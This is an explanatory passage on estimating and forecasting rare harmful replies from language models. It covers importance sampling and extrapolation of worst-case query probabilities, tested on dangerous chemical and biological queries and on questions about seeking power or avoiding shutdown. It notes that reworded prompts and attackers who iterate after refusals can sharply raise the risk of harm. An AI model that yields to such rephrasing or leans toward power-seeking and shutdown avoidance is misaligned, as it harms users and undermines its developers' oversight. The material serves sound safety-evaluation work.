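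Drawing 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often. To correct for this, they count each harmful reply x as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that reply and q(x) is the altered model's. The average over all samples estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful reply.

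For instance, suppose a harmful reply has probability 10⁻⁴ in the original model and 0.1 in the altered version. Among 500 samples from the altered version, about 50 are harmful, and each is given a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.1 = 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 10⁻⁴. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, they would contain no harmful reply 95 per cent of the time. The method works only if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can, and this is guaranteed when the altered model gives every output positive probability.

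The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But direct sampling is a rough benchmark for the rarest replies. If the probability of a harmful reply is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples will contain none 37 per cent of the time.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query, without intending to deceive the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts what a model will do when millions of people ask in their own words.

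### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of many future queries from a small test. They estimate the probability that each test query elicits a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities, much as engineers estimate the height of a 10,000-year wave from a few decades of storm records.

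They assume that −log p, where p is the largest probability among n queries, falls as a power of n. If p is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, then −log p halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast for p is 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A developer who had sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

In the main experiment, a language model generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For speed, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which misses other wordings of the same information. They fitted their formula to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of both from before safety training.

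The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 per cent and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

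The direction of an error matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The new method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases and the simpler one in 72 per cent.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model replies once to each of up to 500,000 queries. This probability could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit a harmful answer. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20.

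A smaller experiment used complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 sets of instructions to the model. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no test instructions had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

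These forecasts all reach at most 1,000 times the number of test queries, but a billion queries in use is a million times as many as 1,000 test queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they have not tested this. They also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. This may hold for ordinary users for a while, but it does not hold for an attacker who changes the prompt after every refusal. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast continuously from real traffic, so that a developer can see the highest probabilities rising and act before a failure occurs.
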